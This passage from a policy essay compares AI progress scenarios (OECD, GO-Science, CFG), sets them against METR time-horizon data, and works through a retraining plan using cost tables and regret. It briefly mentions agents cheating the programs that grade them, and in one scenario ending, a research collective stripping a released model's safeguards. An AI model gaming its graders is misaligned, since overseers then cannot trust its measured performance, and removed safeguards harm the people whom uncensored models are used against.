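These figures look different from the OECD's because Hobbs and colleagues converted METR's minutes into 24-hour days. METR's minutes are working time, so the "24 days" here is three and a half months of full-time work. Hobbs and colleagues also label anything longer than one round-the-clock month ">1 month", which hides how extreme the accelerating curve is. That curve assumes each doubling speeds up by 10%, a figure they call "relatively arbitrary". At 30%, they would expect the same scenario in 2027, and at 3%, in 2034.

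### What a year of measurements rules out

The stall level is 274 minutes, twice GPT-5's horizon. METR added a score of 289 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 to its website in December 2025, so the model had passed the stall level two months before the OECD published it.

That result is weaker than it looks. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the larger set of tasks raised GPT-5's time horizon to 214 minutes and Opus 4.5's to only 320. The stall level on the new tasks is therefore 428 minutes, which Opus 4.5 did not reach. Claude Opus 4.6 passed it in February with a horizon of about 12 hours, although the bottom of its confidence interval, about five hours, was still below 428 minutes. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) also describes a correction to the analysis that cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%, which isn't enough to bring 12 hours back under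 the stall level.

By November the best public models had reached up to 27 hours, on another, harder set of tasks. The stall scenario, a plateau at twice GPT-5's level, could still hold only if that figure were almost four times too high. METR usually treats an error of a factor of two as plausible, so this result is about as strong as evidence against the scenario from one measure can be.

The November 2026 measurement is very weak evidence for the accelerating scenario over the other two growth scenarios. The three curves were only about an hour apart at that point, and the measurement was more than three times as high as any of them. The accelerating curve assumes that doubling times gradually get shorter, but the data could also fit a single jump to a faster steady rate.

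The measurements also can't rule out a stall that starts later. Hobbs and colleagues say that AI could advance quickly until 2027 and then level off. If the horizon stopped growing at twice today's level, it would be 54 hours in 2030, almost exactly where the original "slows" curve ends. Someone who checked only the 2030 figure would conclude that progress had slowed gently and miss the three years without any growth.

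Other abilities could have stalled as well. The OECD paper includes a variant called "AI as a narrow tool", in which AI gets better at programming and proving theorems but not at much else. A defender of the stall scenario could cite 2026 as an example, and Epoch AI does warn that progress may not have sped up on tasks whose answers are hard to check. But the variant also assumes that AI can't chain steps together over long periods, which is hard to believe now that agents finish 27-hour tasks. A stall is harder to rule out in driving and robotics. When the paper came out, the distance a self-driving Tesla could go without help was doubling only every 20 months.

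As the last column of the table shows, the restarted "slows" scenario ends well above the original "continues" scenario. Two departments that both plan for a slowdown could therefore be planning for very different AI systems if one uses the 2025 baseline and the other uses today's.

### Two other sets

GO-Science avoids part of this problem because it defines its scenarios by what people can still do better than AI. In its June 2026 edition, AI outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks if progress slows, matches most people at most tasks if progress continues, and beats experts at nearly all tasks if progress takes off. These definitions go out of date more slowly than ones based on a number of minutes, but it is much harder to tell when AI has met them.

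The British set is also better for planning because it treats AI's effects separately from its abilities. The new edition has six drivers, with job losses now separate from adoption. AI has similar abilities in its two slow scenarios, but the effects differ. In "Slow Burn", few organisations adopt it and job losses stay within certain sectors. In "Open Frontier", adoption is wide, many people lose work and security measures are under strain. The OECD's four scenarios would group these two futures together.

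GO-Science has no scenario in which AI progress stops, and its first key finding is that AI capabilities will continue to increase. It puts likelihoods outside its scope, but leaving out a future amounts to giving it a probability close to zero.

*The future of AI*, from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, includes a plateau among its five scenarios. It builds the scenarios from two questions: whether AI research speeds itself up, and whether one developer or many lead the field. Each scenario has two endings. In "Plateau", developers run short of good data, agents learn to trick the programs that grade them, investment dries up, and by late 2026 progress has slowed further. Early in 2027, the leading company gambles on one last enormous training run.

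It is now late 2026, so this story can be checked. It was right that programmers would routinely use coding agents and that cheating the grader would be a problem. It was wrong about investment by the big cloud companies, which nearly doubled in 2026. Its most interesting error was about compute. In the story, the largest public models used well over 10²⁷ operations by the middle of the year but gained little ability from it. In fact, the largest known run used about half of 10²⁷, most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than a tenth of it, and abilities rose quickly.

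The plateau's second ending is still worth considering. The gamble works, a rival soon releases a similar model that anyone can download, and a research collective bypasses its safeguards. Policymakers, who had treated the breakthrough as an isolated success, are unprepared when hackers start using the uncensored versions that spread online. The same could happen after a real stall, particularly if another technical approach ended it.

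### Choosing before the odds are settled

Preparing early is worthwhile if

p × L > C

where p is the chance that the preparation is needed, L is the loss it would prevent and C is its cost. If €100 million of preparation would prevent a €2 billion loss, it pays whenever p is above 5%. The forecasters who say 8% and 40% can go on arguing, but they should agree to spend the money.

L. Sarma and colleagues set out the usual case for acting early, which is that being unprepared for powerful AI could be disastrous, while staff and testing laboratories hired too soon are still useful. They also give the case against, which is that anyone can justify almost any precaution by imagining a large enough catastrophe, and that the harms of acting too soon are easy to overlook. Early rules can favour big companies that can afford lawyers, and nobody can count the inventions that a bad law prevented.

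Planners who disagree about the odds can look first for choices that do reasonably well in every scenario. For a government, these include having experts who can test AI systems, tracking what AI can do, and keeping in regular contact with other countries. Such choices would still be useful if a different technical approach took over. Other policies depend on when powerful AI arrives. Strict safety rules for the next two years make sense only if it is close, and waiting to see what happens to jobs makes sense only if it isn't. Planners should write the assumed timing next to each of these policies, so that they know what to reconsider if it turns out to be wrong.

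### A ministry plans for retraining

Suppose a labour ministry has to decide how to help office workers who lose their jobs to AI by 2031. A course costs €10,000 per person. Someone who has to wait three years for a place costs another €30,000 in benefits and lost tax, and someone who waits six months costs another €5,000. The ministry has three plans:

- Wait until people lose their jobs, then spend three years setting up courses.
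- Prepare now by spending €100 million on legislation, course design and standby contracts with colleges, which cuts the wait to six months.
- Build now by paying €1 billion for 100,000 places, whether or not anyone needs them. Anyone beyond the first 100,000 waits three years.

The numbers of workers are illustrative, and total costs are in millions of euros.

| Scenario | Workers who need a course | Wait | Prepare | Build |
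|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stalls | 3,000 | 120 | 145 | 1,000 |
| Slows | 20,000 | 800 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Continues | 100,000 | 4,000 | 1,600 | 1,000 |
| Accelerates | 300,000 | 12,000 | 4,600 | 9,000 |

One way to choose between plans without odds is to work out the most each could cost beyond the best plan for the same scenario, which is called its maximum regret. Waiting could cost up to €7.4 billion more than the best plan, building up to €4.4 billion more, and preparing up to €600 million more. This method therefore favors preparing, although it isn't the cheapest plan in every scenario.

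The odds still matter, but less than the argument about them suggests. Even if a stall and a slowdown were the only possible outcomes, waiting would be better than preparing only if a stall were more than 94% likely. The choice between preparing and building is closer. If the ministry expects either "slows" or "continues", building is better only if "continues" is more than 50% likely. The standby contracts let the ministry delay that decision for a year or two, which is a large part of what the €100 million buys.

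The table mistakenly pairs slower progress in AI's abilities with few job losses. In "Open Frontier", one of the British scenarios, progress slows but existing AI spreads widely and displaces many people. If 60,000 workers needed a course, preparing and building would cost the same.

The bottom row has a worse problem. Sarma and colleagues point out that if AI takes over a wide range of office work at once, comparable new jobs may not appear in time, which would make retraining pointless. The €4.6 billion would then pay for courses that don't lead to comparable jobs. The ministry would need emergency income support instead. Passing the law for that can take years, so the ministry should start drafting it now as part of the cheap plan.

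### Triggers for changing the plan

A plan with options needs a rule for when to use them. RAND suggests two thresholds, AI completing multiweek software projects and AI automating more than half of AI research, but both are hard to apply because neither has an agreed test.

Sarma and colleagues are wary of thresholds that trigger a policy automatically. AI has passed professional exams and a series of benchmarks that were expected to last, and no single result changed policy much. Thresholds are hard to choose in advance, people dispute them when AI crosses them, and the right response depends on circumstances nobody foresaw. Crossing a threshold should therefore force a review by a fixed date, with a named official responsible for it.

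The right evidence to act on also depends on the decision. Security agencies should act when a dangerous ability has been demonstrated, even if no product uses it yet. Support for research should continue regardless of the forecasts, because stopping and starting wastes money. If the system for responding already exists, labour policy can mostly follow what happens to jobs and wages, so a new record on a mathematics test wouldn't be a good reason to open more college places. Our ministry might review its plan within a month if office employment falls for two quarters running outside a recession, or if employers report replacing whole teams.

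Triggers can also come too late. Some heads of AI companies expect human-level AI by 2029 or sooner, and Sarma and colleagues accept that much of what they recommend wouldn't be ready by then. A ministry that takes this possibility seriously should start with whatever it can finish soonest.

### The comfortable scenario

People who prefer probabilities object that scenarios without odds let planners choose the one they like. A finance minister who doesn't want to spend money can pick the scenario in which progress stalls, cite the OECD, and truthfully say that its experts found it plausible. Printing four scenarios at equal length also makes them look equally likely. The OECD's stall scenario already looked doubtful when the paper came out, but the format gave readers no reason to take it less seriously than the other three.

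The usual reply is that planners can take just as much comfort from odds. A minister who hears "10% chance of acceleration" may round it down to zero, and many published odds for AI have been badly wrong. Sarma and colleagues also warn against planning around comfortable futures, and argue that tools built for the harder scenarios often work well in the easier ones. The retraining example only partly supports that argument, because the standby contracts are useful in almost every scenario, but 100,000 empty college places would be an expensive mistake if progress slowed.

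People do seem to behave as the objection describes, and the reply is right that a number alone won't stop them. A ministry can do better by requiring planners to state each plan's result in every scenario, including the one they like least. Where the best choice depends on the scenario, officials should also publish the odds at which they would switch. A minister could still choose the plan that suits a stall, but would have to sign a statement that it makes sense only if a stall is more than 94% likely.
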